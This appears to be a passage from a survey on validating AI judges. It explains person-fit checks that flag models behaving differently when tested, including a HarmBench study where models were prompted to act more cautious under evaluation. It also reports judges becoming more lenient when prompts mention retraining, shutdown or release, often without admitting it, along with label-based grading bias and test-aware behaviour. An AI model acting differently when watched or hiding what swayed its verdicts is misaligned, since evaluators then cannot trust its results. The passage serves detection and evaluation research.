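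But the missing flags don't prove that the developers' models behave alike. The narrower ability estimates use the same items that the researchers are testing, so they can absorb a real difference between developers. With only 11 Anthropic models spread over three bands, the test is likely to detect only a large difference. Those models also share training methods, so they are not independent test-takers.

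An evaluator could run the same check with people as one group and AI judges as the other, to find which validation items are unusually hard for judges compared with people of the same overall accuracy. Several people and several judges would have to label the same items. The items would also have to vary in difficulty, because if a group gets every item right, its results don't show which items it finds harder.

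### Failing easy items while passing difficult ones

Person-fit statistics flag answers that are improbable for a test-taker's estimated ability. Suppose a test has four items with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, all with a discrimination of 1. Two judges each pass two items, so the Rasch model estimates an ability of 0 for both. At that ability, the probability of passing only the two easiest items, as one judge did, is 41%. The other judge passed only the two hardest, which has a probability of 0.1%.

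Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a statistic called l_z. If ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers, then

l_z = (ℓ − E[ℓ]) / SD(ℓ),

where E[ℓ] and SD(ℓ) are the mean and standard deviation of ℓ for a test-taker of that ability. In the example, l_z is 0.9 for the first judge and −4.5 for the second. The researchers flagged any model at or below −0.87, a cutoff that also flags 10% of models behaving normally.

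They tested this on HarmBench by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some runs applied this instruction to every item. Others applied it only to the type of harm on which the model usually did worst, or only when a certain phrase appeared.

| Where the model became more cautious | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Its weakest type of harm | 28 of 31 runs (90%) |
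| Items with a certain phrase | 29 of 30 runs (97%) |
| Every item | 11 of 31 runs (35%) |

Uniform caution is harder to detect because the answers look like those of a model that is simply more cautious. But it changes the ability estimate, typically by 1.69 units, so comparing a new 40-item test with the model's earlier estimate detected 84% of these runs. Together, the two checks detected 94 to 97% of runs in each of the three groups.

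These rates come from about 30 runs per group, and the researchers prompted the models to behave differently rather than training them to. They acknowledge that the results don't show that the checks would detect a model trained to evade them.

Even when a check has a high detection rate, most of its flags can be false. If one model in 100 behaved differently under test, and a check caught 95% of those models but also flagged 10% of the others, only about 9% of the flagged models would be ones that behaved differently. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate. A flag on a judge could come from a wrong label, an unfamiliar convention or an item that is easy only for people.

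Person-fit is not very useful on a sample of equally easy items. If all items have the same difficulty and discrimination, any two records with the same number of passes are equally probable, so no pattern of failures can look odd. An evaluator who wants this check needs to include difficult items, even if the judge will mostly see easy ones.

The researchers also compared individual answers, which can show whether a company has replaced the model behind an online service. One service gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items after two months, while ordinary variation would explain only 2.0%. An evaluator who had validated that service as a judge at the start would have had to validate it again.

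### What models report about themselves

A judge's description of how strict or cautious it is may not match its behavior, though asking for one would be much easier than testing the judge. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about typical chatbot behavior, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers. Each model answered all 300 questions 30 times, and its answers were very consistent. But the average correlation between what models reported and how people rated their responses was only 0.09.

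For caution, the correlation was −0.14, even though people and AI judges largely agreed on which models were cautious (0.63). The best result was 0.40, for wordiness. On responsiveness, models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of 0.53 with AI judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's, so an evaluator who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have thought it worked fairly well.

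In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires designed for people on sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behavior when they wrote reference letters, recommended neighborhoods or gave advice, and some correlations were negative. Evaluators therefore have to look at a judge's verdicts, rather than its questionnaire answers, to find out how strict it is.

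### When the prompt mentions consequences

A judge's verdicts may also depend on what the prompt says they will lead to. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight judges label the same 1,520 responses safe or unsafe under four different prompts, for a total of 18,240 verdicts. One prompt mentioned no consequences. The other three each added a short notice that the judged model would be retrained if it scored low, shut down if it scored low, or released to millions of users if it scored high.

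The largest shift they highlight came from a DeepSeek-R1 model judging subtly harmful responses. It labeled 33.1% of them unsafe when no consequences were mentioned, but 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the share of responses labeled unsafe, calculated from the study's detailed results for all three judges and all three notices.

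| Type of response | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly harmful | −5.9 | −1.3 |
| Clearly harmful | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Safe and helpful | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Refusal | −0.6 | 0.0 |

On HarmBench, the shift was more than twice as large for subtly harmful responses as for clearly harmful ones. A validation sample of clear cases would therefore have underestimated the shift. More lenient verdicts on safe responses are an improvement, because some of those responses had been wrongly labeled unsafe.

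The effect was less consistent than the study's summary suggests. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points toward leniency across the two benchmarks, depending on the judge and the notice, but their detailed results show averages of 0.3 to 2.6 points. Of the 72 comparisons, 46 moved toward leniency, 16 moved toward strictness and 10 did not change. On MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 became up to 12.5 points more lenient toward flawed answers but up to 11.3 points stricter toward refusals.

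The researchers searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 cases and found no mentions of the consequences. The search may have missed something, because its terms included "consequence" and "production", which we would expect to appear occasionally in so much reasoning about harmful requests. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also found that judges often changed their verdicts without acknowledging the irrelevant information that had influenced them.

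The study did not test an added notice that leaves out the consequences, so some of the shift could come simply from changing the prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared differently worded versions of the same request across 25 judges. On all four tasks, rewording the request reduced agreement more than repeating it unchanged did.

Ordinary choices about the prompt can have much larger effects. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points when judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, and that switching models could change leniency by up to 56.1 points. Many verdicts can also change while the average barely shifts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) told a judge to put accuracy first. The share of questions with changed results was 6.7 percentage points higher than in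 ordinary reruns, but the overall score barely moved.

The notices also did not make a case high-stakes in the sense used here, where a wrong verdict seriously harms someone. Two of them concerned only what would happen to the judged model. The third implied a risk to users, which should have made the judges more cautious, but they were usually more lenient.

Clear rules may keep irrelevant information from swaying a judge. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional stories to cases that institutions decide by fixed rules and found strong evidence that the stories had no effect on eight language models' decisions. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, irrelevant information changed verdicts more on creative writing than on factual answers. If this pattern is general, a judge's steadiness on cases with a clear rule is weak evidence that it will be steady on contested ones.

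### Newer models, and prompts that look like tests

Consequences stated in a prompt can also influence leading models' answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and an answer on the other side would send it to a bad one. The threshold was the model's own median answer when the prompt mentioned no donation, so an unaffected model would favor the good cause half the time. GPT-5.6 favored it about 58% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time.

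The giraffe-spot experiment tested estimation, where a guess can shift a lot, but another of their experiments tested judging. AI agents graded responses that all came from one model but were labeled with the names of different models. Every agent gave higher scores to responses labeled as coming from more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

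Betley and colleagues also found that adding a note saying the prompt was an evaluation reduced bias on the donation questions on average. If judges respond the same way, they could seem less biased in a validation that looks like a test than they are in use. But the direction of the effect may vary. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered models' internal sense of being tested, and the effects on their own safety behavior differed between models and tasks.

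None of these experiments held a judge's cases fixed and changed only whether the task looked like a test. Someone who already uses a judge could do this by mixing labeled cases, including hard ones, into its normal work and also giving it the same cases in an obvious test. If the judge's results differ more between the two settings than between repeated runs in the same setting, its test results are a poor guide to how it works in practice.
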